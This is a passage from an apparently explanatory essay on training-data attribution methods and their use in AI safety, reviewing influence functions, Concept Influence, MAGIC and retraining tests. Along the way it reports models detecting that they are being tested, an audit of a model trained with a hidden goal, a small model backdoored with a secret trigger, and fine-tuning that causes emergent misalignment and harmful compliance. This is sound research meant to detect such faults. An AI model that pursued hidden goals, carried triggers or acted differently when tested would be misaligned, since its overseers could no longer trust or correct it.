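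Another reply is that some methods look for unexpected behaviour without a query. The DeepMind team, for example, searched transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful attempts at tasks. It reasoned that anything the model learned at this stage should appear somewhere in the transcripts. It found signs that the model sometimes detected that it was being tested, and odd expressions of frustration such as "My trust in reality is fading".

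In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and asked other researchers to discover it. These researchers had a dataset that included a small share of obviously suspicious training documents. Nanda and colleagues note that, because of this, some of the successful solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search", and they doubt that these would work on a real hidden goal.

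Both cases show that studying training data can reveal faults that nobody had described in advance. But neither investigation required an estimate of how the model would differ without particular training examples, so the cases support studying training data more than they support attribution. Some influence measures also need no target, such as the one in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026). Such a measure could direct researchers to data that strongly affected the model, but someone would still have to work out whether the effect was dangerous.

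The scope argument is therefore a good reason to fund methods that find faults before methods that explain them, if there is only enough money for one. It is a much weaker reason to reject attribution altogether, because developers already know of many faults they cannot explain.

### Choosing better training data

Attribution can also help developers build more capable models. To improve a model's maths, a researcher can use correct solutions to maths problems as the query, then train the model on the examples that help most. Cheng and colleagues are concerned that this use of attribution could speed up AI development.

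The best-known evidence comes from fine-tuning. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) stored a compressed gradient for each example in a large dataset and compared it with gradients from the target task. Training on the best-scoring 5% often gave better results than training on the full dataset, and it beat training on a random 5% by 2 to 5 points on every model and test. The chosen examples tended to need the same kind of reasoning as the target task, while simpler methods picked examples on similar topics. A small model could choose data for a larger one, which reduces the compute needed for selection.

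*Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) classifies *LESS* as a first-order method, which uses gradients without the Hessian and so does not compute the full influence function. *LESS* still shows that approximate attribution can be good enough to choose data.

Other researchers have since applied the idea to every main stage of training. *BLISS* (2025) predicts the influence of pre-training examples and keeps the top 20%. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* extends influence-based selection to reinforcement learning, where computing gradients takes a lot of compute because the model usually has to attempt each problem first. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026) reduces the compute needed for selection by reusing old gradients. For instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient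 Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes influence-based scoring and quality filtering as the two main families of selection methods.

At least one company has used influence scores to build a model it released. *MobileLLM-R1* (Zhao, Chang et al., 2025) describes how a team at Meta decided how much of each data source to use when pre-training a family of models with fewer than a billion parameters. The team picked roughly 10,000 representative examples from each source and used them to build test sets for code, maths and general knowledge. At ten points during training, it estimated how each example affected the model's loss on all three sets, and it gave more weight to sources whose examples scored well.

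Models trained on the resulting mixture predicted the text of code, maths and general reasoning benchmarks better than models trained on an equal mixture, although the team had not used those benchmarks to choose the mixture. The 950-million-parameter model, trained on 4.2 trillion tokens, matched or beat Qwen3-0.6B, trained on 36 trillion, on several reasoning benchmarks. Influence scores account for only part of this result, because Meta's model had over 50% more parameters than Qwen's, and the team also started with good datasets and trained the model in further stages. Only the comparison with an equal mixture isolates the effect of the weighting.

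One defence of interpretability against the capabilities argument is less convincing for attribution. In the comments on *A Rocket Interpretability Analogy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader doubted that anyone had yet used interpretability to make a major contribution to capabilities that would not have happened otherwise. Developers clearly do use attribution to improve models, but it is uncertain how much worse those models would have been without it.

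Cheng and colleagues reply that the benefits for alignment will probably outweigh this harm in the long run. But evidence since 2024 suggests that the harm will come first, because choosing data requires less accuracy than diagnosing a fault. A developer who picks 5% of a dataset can include thousands of useless examples and still get a better model, but a few misleading documents may lead an investigator to the wrong conclusion about why a model deceived someone.

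A better reply is that safety researchers probably add little to the harm. Companies have strong commercial reasons to select good data, and they have ways to do it without attribution. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* lists several, from matching short sequences of words to measuring how well a model predicts each example. If a safety researcher declined to work on attribution, companies would probably still improve their data at almost the same rate.

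How much a researcher adds to capabilities also depends on the project. Reducing the compute and storage that gradients require helps anyone who wants to choose training data for a more capable model. Investigating why one post-trained model misbehaves, as Rosser proposes, does much less to help a company do that. The capabilities argument is therefore a stronger reason to choose investigations like Rosser's over work on gradient efficiency than to leave the field.

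### Results that arrive too late

Research that takes years to become useful is worth less if dangerous AI arrives first. Nanda and colleagues want their work to pay off within about ten years. They particularly value results within two to five years because they think scenarios where AGI arrives that soon are the most important to influence. They do not apply this argument to attribution, but it is easy to do so using Cheng and colleagues' timetable.

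Cheng and colleagues expected researchers to need one to two years to show that attribution stays accurate when gradients are compressed and to develop better ways of checking its accuracy. An AI company would then need at least another year, and perhaps two or three, to make it work on its largest models. By these estimates, counted from mid-2024, attribution would become a practical research tool for those models between mid-2026 and mid-2029.

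Forecasts made in 2026 differ on whether that is soon enough. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a roughly 60% chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, according to the news site The Decoder. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, under a demanding definition and assuming it arrives before 2100.

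A tool ready in 2029 would probably miss the period when developers most needed it if Clark is right, but a delay of a few years would matter little if developers have about two decades to use the tool, as the median expert forecasts. Even *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of the pragmatic approach on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that slow, open-ended interpretability research is hard to argue for when timelines are short. Under either forecast, Nanda and colleagues would want regular evidence of progress, since they think research with quick feedback advances faster even if AGI is 20 years away.

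The timing argument is strongest for pre-training data, because Cheng and colleagues expected attribution to become practical much earlier for fine-tuned models. Someone who expects AGI within a few years could therefore support attribution for post-training but give low priority to attribution across all of pre-training.

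## The case for joining attribution to the study of model internals

A third view is that attribution and mechanistic interpretability work better together, whereas ranking them against each other assumes that they compete. Attribution needs a query, and a concept found inside the model may make a better query than a sentence of its output. Mechanistic interpretability can describe a component in detail without explaining why training produced it, and attribution can look for the explanation in the training data.

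Researchers who ignore training can misread what they find inside a model. *Position* (2026), which urges researchers to study how models develop during training, gives the example of neurons that respond to only one class of output. These neurons once looked like a promising way to interpret neural networks, but later work showed that they were a leftover from early training.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, does not count attribution as a mechanistic method, because it traces behaviour to the training data without examining the computation in between. The survey covers attribution anyway, since researchers increasingly study a model's internals to form a hypothesis about where a behaviour came from, then test it with attribution or a search of the training data.

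### One calculation, three uses

The two fields already share many of their tools. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that separate research communities explain a model's output by its training data, its internal components or parts of its input. All three communities remove pieces and measure the effect, follow gradients, or fit a simple linear formula to the results.

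The linear formula shows how closely the methods match. Suppose a researcher wants to explain a measured quantity f, such as the probability of a particular answer, by k pieces that can each be present or absent. Each piece has a variable m, which is 1 if the piece is present and 0 if it is absent. The researcher measures f for many combinations and finds the values of b and w that fit best:

f ≈ b + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ.

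The weight w of a piece is its attribution score. Three well-known methods use this formula for different pieces:

| Method | What each variable switches on or off | What one measurement requires |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Part of the input, such as a word | Running the model once |
| COAR | An internal component | Running the model once with some components disabled |
| Datamodels | A training example | Training a new model |

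The methods also share a weakness, which is that they handle redundancy poorly. Suppose either of two documents is enough to teach a model a fact, so that f is 1 if at least one is present and 0 if neither is. The best linear fit to the four possible combinations gives each document a weight of 0.5, and predicts 0.25 with neither document, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both. Every prediction is wrong, though the weights are more useful than leave-one-out scores, which are zero for both documents. Two internal components that can each do the same job would produce the same numbers. A researcher who finds a better way to handle redundancy in one field could therefore try it in the other.

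Zhang and colleagues also argue that studying only one part of a model is not enough to understand it. For example, an analysis of the input might suggest that a model ignores sensitive information, while an analysis of its neurons shows that some encode biased patterns. They acknowledge the opposing view that these fields have benefited from developing separately and will continue to benefit from it.

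Shared mathematics makes techniques easier to transfer between the two fields, but it doesn't settle that disagreement, because a developer with a particular safety problem may still need only one kind of explanation. Methods that combine the two fields and then check their answers by retraining provide better evidence.

### Using a concept as the query

Concept Influence is the clearest example of such a method. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues introduced it in *Concept Influence* (February 2026). Most of them work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and the others are at EleutherAI and the University of Toronto.

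Influence functions have a known problem. They often pick out training examples that share words with the query instead of examples that taught the behaviour. With an ordinary query, they score training examples by how much each one raised the probability of every token in a response, including tokens that have nothing to do with the behaviour of interest. A single response also can't represent every form of a behaviour such as sycophancy, which can be worded in many ways.

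The influence function works for any measured quantity that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so Kowal and colleagues changed the quantity. They first chose a direction v in the activations of one layer that represents a concept, such as a probe for "evil". They then ran the fine-tuned model on test questions and selected the responses that most strongly showed the trait. If a(x) is the layer's activations on a text x, the strength of the concept is

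f(x) = v · a(x).

The gradient of this f replaces the gradient of the loss on the query, and the rest of the influence-function calculation stays the same. The score estimates how much the example strengthened the concept in the model's activations. It does not depend on how much the example raised the probability of particular words. The test response still affects the score, because the gradient of f depends on the text the model is processing.

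In one example from Kowal and colleagues, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, and also mentioned identity verification, privacy and freedom of speech. When they grouped the training examples by topic, ordinary influence functions gave the highest scores to topics such as legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence favoured slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. This is only one response, but the ordinary influence functions made the kind of error that Concept Influence should correct.

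### Why a probe can stand in for an influence function

Kowal and colleagues also show that scoring training examples with a probe, which takes far less compute, is a rough approximation of Concept Influence.

Suppose the model takes one small training step of size η on an example z. Its parameters move by −η∇L(z), so the strength of the concept on a test text x changes by about

−η ∇f(x)ᵀ ∇L(z).

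This expression leaves out the inverse Hessian, which amounts to assuming that the parameters move equally easily in every direction. Let J(x) be the matrix that records how each activation on x changes with each parameter, and let g be the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the activations. By the chain rule, ∇f(x) is J(x)ᵀv and ∇L(z) is J(z)ᵀg. The change becomes

−η vᵀ M g, where M = J(x) J(z)ᵀ.

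The matrix M describes how a change the model learns from the training text carries over to the test text. Replacing M with the identity matrix leaves −η v · g, which does not depend on the test text.

The vector −g is the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training answer more likely. A researcher can estimate this direction without computing any gradients by comparing the activations on the training answer with those on the answer the model would have written itself. This gives a score called Projection Difference:

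v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)].

Vector Filter leaves out the model's own answer and computes only v · a(training answer), which is a probe's reading on the training example.

Kowal and colleagues call both scores first-order approximations, but only the first expression relies on the change being small. The later steps replace or remove whole terms, which can lose information. For example, in a network with a single layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, M equals the identity matrix times the dot product of the layer's inputs on the two texts. Replacing M with the identity therefore discards the information about how similar the training text is to the test text. M is more complicated in a real language model, but this loss probably helps explain why the shortcuts work worse when the two kinds of text are very different.

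The shortcuts are much faster. Kowal and colleagues timed each method on 1,000 training examples, without counting the time needed to prepare the Hessian:

| Method | Needs gradients? | Time | Speed compared with influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Yes | 1,161 seconds | – |
| Concept Influence | Yes | 1,170 seconds | About the same |
| Projection Difference | No | 142 seconds | About 8 times as fast |
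| Vector Filter | No | 57 seconds | About 20 times as fast |

The speed-up of over 20 times therefore comes from Vector Filter, which omits the gradients and curvature that connect an influence function to the counterfactual effect. Choosing a concept as the query saves no time by itself. Because the faster methods lack that connection, developers who use them have even more reason to check the results by retraining.

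### Testing Concept Influence by retraining

Kowal and colleagues did retrain their models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on four datasets known to cause emergent misalignment: extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and incorrect maths solutions. Half of the examples in each dataset were benign. They ranked the examples with each method, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, and trained again. Another language model then scored the new model's answers for evil or sycophancy.

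For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the highest-scoring 10% to 20% of examples could produce a more evil model than training on the full dataset. With insecure code, the full dataset gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while a selected subset gave about 10. But Projection Difference did better than Concept Influence at reducing Qwen's sycophancy on the opinion and medical datasets.

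The shortcuts were competitive when the fine-tuning data resembled the test questions. They were much less accurate under distribution shift, when the two kinds of text differed substantially. On the maths dataset, for example, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to identify the examples that made the model evil. The rankings from the probe-based methods also differed so much from those of ordinary influence functions that Kowal and colleagues think the two families measure fundamentally different kinds of influence. The derivation explains where the shortcuts come from but doesn't guarantee that their results will match those of influence functions.

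Vector Filter worked best on a more realistic dataset, OpenAssistant Conversations, which contains more than 10,000 human-written conversation trees and is about 2% to 3% toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of the English data raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of the data that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Some of the difference in evil scores may have come from training on less data, since the model became less safe as the amount of data grew. Because the probe-based methods need only the base model, Kowal and colleagues note that developers can use them to anticipate the effects of data before fine-tuning.

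A smaller experiment addresses the objection that attribution only helps with behaviour someone has already seen or suspected. The researchers trained a model with 33 million parameters to give malicious responses whenever a prompt contained a secret trigger. They compared the model's internal features before and after this training, and used the new features as the concepts for attribution. This method ranked the training examples that caused the behaviour near the top, without using any knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. The best features gave an average precision of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

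This shows well how studying a model's internals can supply a missing query. But the model was tiny, its hidden behaviour was crude, and the researchers had a clean copy for comparison. Finding a subtle goal that a large model acquired gradually during pre-training would be much harder.

### Which data builds a circuit?

Attribution can also explain why a known component formed. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) studied induction heads, which help a language model continue patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in a text, an induction head makes B more likely the next time A appears. Researchers had long suspected that these heads enable in-context learning, a model's ability to use information from earlier in its prompt.

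Chen and colleagues replaced the usual query with a measure of how well a particular head does this job, and restricted the gradients and the Hessian to that head's parameters. They then scored all the training data from the period when the heads formed, for four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters.

To test whether the most influential examples affected the heads, they repeated that part of training. Removing these examples, at most 10% of the data, made the heads form later or more weakly, and inserting extra copies made them form sooner. Removing or adding the same number of random examples had almost no effect. The most influential examples contained highly repetitive text, such as XML, LaTeX code and meaningless strings of repeated letters.

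In-context learning rose and fell with the heads, which supports the suspected link between them but does not prove it. Repetitive text could have improved both separately, and Chen and colleagues accept that hidden common causes remain possible. Even so, attribution gave mechanistic interpretability a new kind of experiment, in which researchers investigate a mechanism by changing the training data.

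In the same study, the heads eventually reached about the same strength with or without the influential examples, and they kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in the period they studied. The influential examples affected how quickly the heads formed, but no small set of examples was necessary for them to form. If a dangerous mechanism developed in the same way, trying to repair the model by deleting the top-ranked data would only delay the mechanism.

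Chen and colleagues applied the method to two larger models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They only inspected the top-ranked text and did not retrain the models, so it is uncertain whether the causal results hold at that scale.

### From circuits to refusals

Induction heads are unusually well understood, but for most behaviour that matters for safety, nobody has identified a component to trace to training data. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (June 2026), Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr tried to avoid this problem by tracing a simple formula for the behaviour instead.

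One study examined when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refuses a request. Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers selected 75 features whose activity differed between harmful and harmless prompts, and fitted a linear formula that uses those features to predict the model's tendency to refuse. They then simulated one training step on each of 200 fine-tuning examples and calculated how each step would change the formula's weights. A weight can change because the model represents prompts differently, or because it refuses more or less often given the same representation, and the method separates these two effects.

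The analysis found side effects that a person reading the examples would probably miss. One example taught the model to refuse to write a story about murdering a warthog. As expected, it strengthened the formula's link between violent scenes and refusal. It also linked questions about religious and ethnic groups more strongly to refusal, and questions about copyright more strongly to compliance.

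To check whether such findings were useful, Habibi and colleagues removed examples that seemed to affect the wrong features and fine-tuned the model again. Accuracy on 200 test prompts rose from 79.5% to 84% when people reviewed the flagged examples before removing them, but only to 80% when removal was automatic. The larger gain is nine prompts, and it is weak evidence that the method chose the right data, because Habibi and colleagues trained each model only once and did not compare the result with removing random examples.

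The formula is also a poor substitute for the model. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it correctly predicted whether the model would refuse 69.6% of the time, compared with 68% for always guessing the more common outcome. The researchers acknowledge that the method attributes changes in the formula to the training data, so it misses any changes in the model that the formula does not capture.

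### Searching the web for the origins of misalignment

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, August 2026) used internal features to look further back, into pre-training, for the kind of text behind emergent misalignment. One explanation is that a model learns about villainous characters during pre-training, and that fine-tuning on bad examples makes it act like one.

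Researchers fine-tuned four open-weight models on harmful advice and on good advice about the same subjects, then compared how active the models' sparse-autoencoder features were. Features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation became more active after training on harmful advice. To test whether these features caused the misbehaviour, they artificially strengthened them in the well-behaved models. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Strengthening random features almost never had this effect.

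To trace the features to text, Vetter and colleagues then ranked one million web documents from Dolma 3, an open collection of training data, by how strongly they activated each of 23 features that could cause misalignment. The top documents often described villains, domination and abuse, although features for sarcasm and jailbreaks responded to a style of writing found across many topics.

These documents were a proxy for the models' real pre-training data, which is not public, so the ranking cannot show what the models were trained on. Even if a document was in the real data, a high score would show only that it activates the feature, not that it helped create it, because a feature can respond just as strongly to text the model has never seen.

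Vetter and colleagues tested the documents by fine-tuning models on them. Training on the top 1,000 documents for each feature made 21 of the 23 features more active, so the top-ranked documents were relevant. But training on human-written documents did not reliably make the models misaligned. The highest misalignment rate for any model was 4.6%, and about a third of that model's answers were incoherent.

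The results changed when a language model used the same documents as inspiration for new questions and answers. After training on these, Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time and few incoherent ones. When the questions and answers were based on random documents, the misalignment rate was 4.0%. The subject of the documents therefore mattered, but so did the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style, which the experiment could not separate. This makes it doubtful that removing the top-ranked web pages from pre-training would prevent emergent misalignment. Testing that directly would require changing the pre-training data and training again, which Vetter and colleagues did not have the resources to do.

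### If the concept is wrong

Methods like these carry over any error in the concept or feature they start from. If a direction labelled "evil" really represents melodramatic writing, the method will accurately trace the origins of melodrama, and the researcher will mistake them for the origins of evil.

This is a realistic concern, especially for sparse autoencoders. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* that researchers working on vision models mostly judge features by indirect measures or by looking at examples, without measuring whether the features match the intended concept. In the refusal study, one feature responded both to requests for conspiracy theories and to routine tasks involving email subject lines, so the formula had to give both uses the same weight. A single label can hide such a mixture,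 and language models wrote first drafts of many labels in both the refusal study and the persona-feature study.

The best reply is that researchers can test the result without trusting the label. Kowal and colleagues used a direction to choose which examples to remove, but judged the retrained models by their answers. If the direction had represented something irrelevant, removing those examples should not have made the models less evil. An ordinary query can also skew the ranking, because accidental details in a single response can dominate it, as the legal terms did in the revenge example.

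A successful test shows only that the concept was good enough to select data for that behaviour in that model. The label could still be wrong, so the same direction could fail on other data, as Vector Filter did on the maths mistakes. The reply is also much weaker for pre-training, where researchers can rarely retrain models because it takes too many resources. A mistaken concept could go unnoticed there, and a list of plausible documents would make the mistake more convincing.

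## Do the estimates match what retraining shows?

The most direct way to check an attribution method is to change the training data, retrain the model and compare the result with the method's prediction. Researchers have done this for many small models and a few medium-sized ones. The predictions ranged from near-perfect to no better than chance, mostly because researchers tested different methods on very different kinds of training.

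### How researchers test accuracy

The simplest test is leave-one-out retraining for a sample of perhaps 50 or 200 examples. If the attribution method is accurate, removing the examples it ranked highest will raise the loss on the query most. But in a large dataset, random variation between training runs can hide these effects.

Removing many top-ranked examples at once has a larger effect than removing one. For example, deleting the 500 highest-scoring examples should harm the model's performance on the query much more than deleting 500 random ones. This test resembles what a developer would do to repair a model, and Kowal and colleagues used it for Concept Influence. But it only checks the top-ranked examples, so a method can pass by finding some examples that matter while missing others that matter more.

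The most common measure is the linear datamodeling score, which tests predictions about random subsets. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) describes the steps. The researcher draws many random subsets of the same size, such as 1% of the training data, and adds up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset to predict how the query's loss will change without them. The researcher then retrains without each subset and measures the loss. The score is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, which is 1 if their orders match, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if the order is reversed. Researchers usually average it over many queries.

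Suppose a researcher removes five subsets, one at a time:

| Subset removed | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted rank of the loss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Actual rank of the loss | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Squared difference | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4. With n subsets, the correlation is 1 minus six times this sum, divided by n(n² − 1):

1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8.

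The method swapped the neighbours in two pairs and got everything else right. But five subsets are too few to show much. Of the 120 possible orders, 8 would score at least 0.8, so random guesses would do this well about once in 15 attempts. Careful studies use dozens or hundreds of subsets, each of which needs its own training run.

The score depends only on ranks, so a method can overestimate every effect tenfold without lowering its score. A high-scoring method could also fail to predict what happens when a developer deletes every document on one subject, because the score is based on random subsets. A random 1% of the data, for example, will almost never contain all of the articles that state where Marie Curie was born.

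Because retraining takes so much compute, some researchers test attribution on practical tasks instead. DATE-LM, a 2025 benchmark by Cathy Jiao, Yijun Pan and colleagues, covers choosing training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and finding the source of a factual answer. No method was best on every task, and simpler methods were sometimes competitive. These results are useful to anyone with the same task, but they only indirectly test whether a method estimates an example's effect on the model. A method can find a toxic example just by recognising toxic language.

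### Evidence that influence functions fail

Koh and Liang's predictions closely matched retraining for a logistic regression. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Samyadeep Basu, Phillip Pope and Soheil Feizi (2021) tested whether this holds for neural networks. Their datasets ranged from Iris, with measurements of 150 flowers, to ImageNet, with more than a million photographs. Influence functions were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Accuracy also varied between queries, and for some networks it depended on training with weight decay, a penalty that keeps the parameters small.

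Li and colleagues reported similar problems for language models. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, two chat models with about 7 billion parameters, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model fixed. In their most relevant test, the fine-tuning data combined 20 examples of harmful answers with varying numbers of benign ones. The researchers took harmful answers from the fine-tuned models as queries and checked how often each method's top-ranked training example was one of the harmful 20. They compared three gradient-based methods with a similarity method that matches the model's activations on the two texts:

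| Harmful share of the data | Llama2-7B, best gradient method | Llama2-7B, similarity | Mistral-7B, best gradient method | Mistral-7B, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 98% | 93% | 100% |
| 25% | 53% | 98% | 35% | 98% |
| 8% | 7% | 98% | 21% | 96% |

The gradient methods did well only when half of the data was harmful, which would be unusual in practice. In one case, the examples they ranked highest for a set of instructions on insider trading were about recycling paper and linear regression.

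This is a real failure, because the harmful examples did cause the behaviour. Llama2-7B complied with about 90% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on a mixture of benign and harmful examples, but with only 0.5% after fine-tuning on benign examples alone. But the similarity method's advantage is smaller than it appears in the table. When Li and colleagues went further down the rankings, to include as many examples as there were harmful ones, only 16% of the similarity method's choices for Mistral-7B were harmful in the 8% mixture, compared with 11% for the best gradient method.

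Another of their tests is less convincing. It assumes that the most influential training sentences for a sentence expressing one emotion will express the same emotion. The gradient methods' top choice did so for about 30% of queries on Llama2-7B, against 89% for the similarity method. But nobody retrained the model to check whether those sentences mattered most, and scoring by shared emotion favours methods that measure resemblance. An angry sentence might help a model recognise a sad one, much as pictures of dogs helped Koh and Liang's classifier recognise a fish.

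Li and colleagues name three causes of failure. For models this large, researchers can only approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient, which introduces errors. The formula also requires that fine-tuning has converged, and nobody can be sure that it has. The third cause, which they consider the most fundamental, is that a change in a model's parameters does not necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour.

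Better calculations could solve the first two problems. The third would remain, although it is partly a problem with the query. An influence function converts the change in parameters into a change in the loss on a particular text, but a model can become slightly less likely to write one exact harmful reply while remaining just as likely to comply in other words. A better measure of the behaviour, such as the concept directions that Kowal and colleagues used, might reduce this problem.

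The strongest negative evidence comes from retraining experiments by Ilyas and Engstrom. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, after removing random subsets of 1% of the data. Two leading methods, TRAK and EK-FAC (the Hessian approximation that Grosse and colleagues used), predicted the results no better than random guessing.

### What influence functions do estimate

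The main reply is that these tests compare influence functions with the wrong quantity. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Juhan Bae, Nathan Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. Two are calculation errors, from treating curves as straight lines and from solving the equations approximately. The other three arise because the formula estimates something other than the result of retraining from scratch. It starts from the trained parameters instead of new random ones, keeps the model close to them, and treats training as finished when it may not be.

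The researchers then defined the quantity that influence functions usually approximate well, which they called the proximal Bregman response function. Let θ̂ be the parameters of the trained model. As in the original derivation, ε is the extra weight on example z, so −1/n removes it. The new quantity is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ D(θ, θ̂; xᵢ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ̂‖².

The first term penalises changes to the model's outputs on the training data. For a language model, D measures how far the predicted probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The second term raises or lowers the loss on z, and the third penalises changes to the parameters, with strength λ. In effect, the model unlearns one example while changing as little else as possible.

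This definition avoids two problems with the original derivation. If ε is zero, the best θ is exactly θ̂, because both penalties are zero there, so it does not matter whether training had converged. The curvature of the first term at θ̂ is a matrix G, known as the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is never negative in any direction. Adding λ makes it positive in every direction, so it always has an inverse. The same steps as before then give

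Δ ≈ −ε (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂),

where I is the identity matrix. This is the original influence function with G + λI in place of the Hessian, and practical methods commonly make this replacement anyway.

The new quantity is useful for studying the existing model. It can identify mislabelled examples or show which training texts the model treats as related to a query. Grosse and colleagues used it instead of retraining when they checked their 810-million-parameter model. But it may poorly predict the result of retraining from the start, because the new run could fit the data differently. The reply therefore supports using influence functions to understand a model much more than to repair one.

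Dennis Wei, Inkit Padhi and colleagues made a related argument in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024). Someone who downloads a model often has its final parameters but no record of how it was trained, so they propose measuring how sensitive the final model is to each example. Their standard is further training, in which a researcher continues training the model with and without the example and compares the results. The researcher averages over several runs to reduce the effects of chance and adjusts for changes that further training would cause anyway.

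The existing gradient-based methods all approximate the effect of further training, but in different ways. Methods that ignore the Hessian were sometimes accurate, but their accuracy fell as further training went on. Influence functions were more stable but, surprisingly, less accurate. Further training is practical because each run can be short. However, an example that the model has already fully learned from may have no further effect, in which case an investigator looking for the origin of a behaviour would miss it.

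### Following the training run

Methods that follow the training path try to estimate the original counterfactual more faithfully. Suppose a model learns by plain gradient descent for T steps with a learning rate η, which sets the size of each step. If the researcher leaves example z out of step t, the parameters immediately differ by η times the gradient of the loss on z. Each later step then changes this difference. If Hₛ is the curvature at step s, the step multiplies the difference by I − ηHₛ. The change in the query's loss at the end of training is therefore roughly

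η ∇L(query, θ_T)ᵀ (I − ηH_{T−1}) … (I − ηH_{t+1}) ∇L(z, θₜ).

With one parameter, the product in the middle is easy to calculate. If η is 0.1 and the curvature is always 1, every step multiplies the difference by 0.9. A difference introduced 10 steps before the end shrinks to 35% of its original size, and one introduced 50 steps before the end shrinks to 0.5%. If the curvature is always −1, every step multiplies the difference by 1.1, and after 50 steps it is about 117 times its original size. Neural networks have directions of both positive and negative curvature, so some early influences fade while others grow.

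TracIn, which multiplies the two gradients at several saved points, leaves out the product in the middle:

Σ ηₜ ∇L(query, θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ).

TracIn ignores how later training steps change an example's effect, so it counts an early effect that faded as much as a late one that lasted. SOURCE includes those changes, but it assumes constant curvature within each segment of training, which reduces the effect of hundreds of steps to a short formula.

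MAGIC calculates the product exactly, using an algorithm called REPLAY that works backwards through training. REPLAY starts with the gradient of the query's loss at the end of training and loads the saved state from one step earlier. It calculates how much a small change in each example's weight at that step would have changed the final loss, then updates the gradient so that it applies to the earlier state. It repeats this process until it reaches the start of training. An example's score is the sum of its contributions across all steps. The saved state includes the optimiser's stored information about previous gradients as well as the model's parameters, so the calculation reflects how the developer trained the model.

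### How accurate is MAGIC?

MAGIC has the best reported results against retraining. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the data, its linear datamodeling score was 0.96 for ResNet-9, a small image classifier, compared with 0.25 for the best older method. For Gemma-2B, where the older methods did no better than chance, MAGIC scored 0.97. Its predicted losses were also close to the true ones in absolute terms, while the older methods' predictions had the wrong order of magnitude.

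*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) found similar accuracy using 300 retrained models for each test. MAGIC scored 0.91 on ResNet-9 with 1% of the data removed, and 0.995 on a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on simple stories. With 5% removed, the ResNet-9 score fell to 0.78, because MAGIC's predictions are linear approximations that get worse as the change in the data grows.

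The first condition for this accuracy is that the retrained models must use the same starting parameters and data order as the original. Ilyas and Engstrom defend this choice by arguing that people often want to know about a specific model, and that averaging accurate predictions for many runs would also predict the average result. But the condition complicates the comparison with older methods, which are designed to predict the average over possible runs and can't account for the peculiarities of a single run.

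Training must also be smooth, so that doubling a very small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the change in the query's loss. Many standard training procedures are not smooth in this sense, and adapting them can take work. One solution is to train normally for a few hundred steps and analyse only the training after that, but this leaves the earliest data out of the attribution.

Finally, each query needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model once. This is reasonable for a single query about a small model. Researchers can combine several queries in one pass, but Chen and colleagues found that this sharply reduces accuracy. With 50 passes for 500 queries, their best method scored 0.34 on ResNet-9 and 0.39 on the language model.

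The same experiments show that the choice of accuracy measure can change which method looks better. With 100 passes on ResNet-9, one method estimated the full table of influence scores with a relative error of 0.16, but its linear datamodeling score was 0.34. Another method had a larger error, 0.78, but a better score, 0.45. The error measure gives most weight to queries on which the training data has large effects, whereas the linear datamodeling score weights every query equally. A method can therefore be nearly right about the largest effects and still rank the data poorly for a typical query.

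### Where the errors come from

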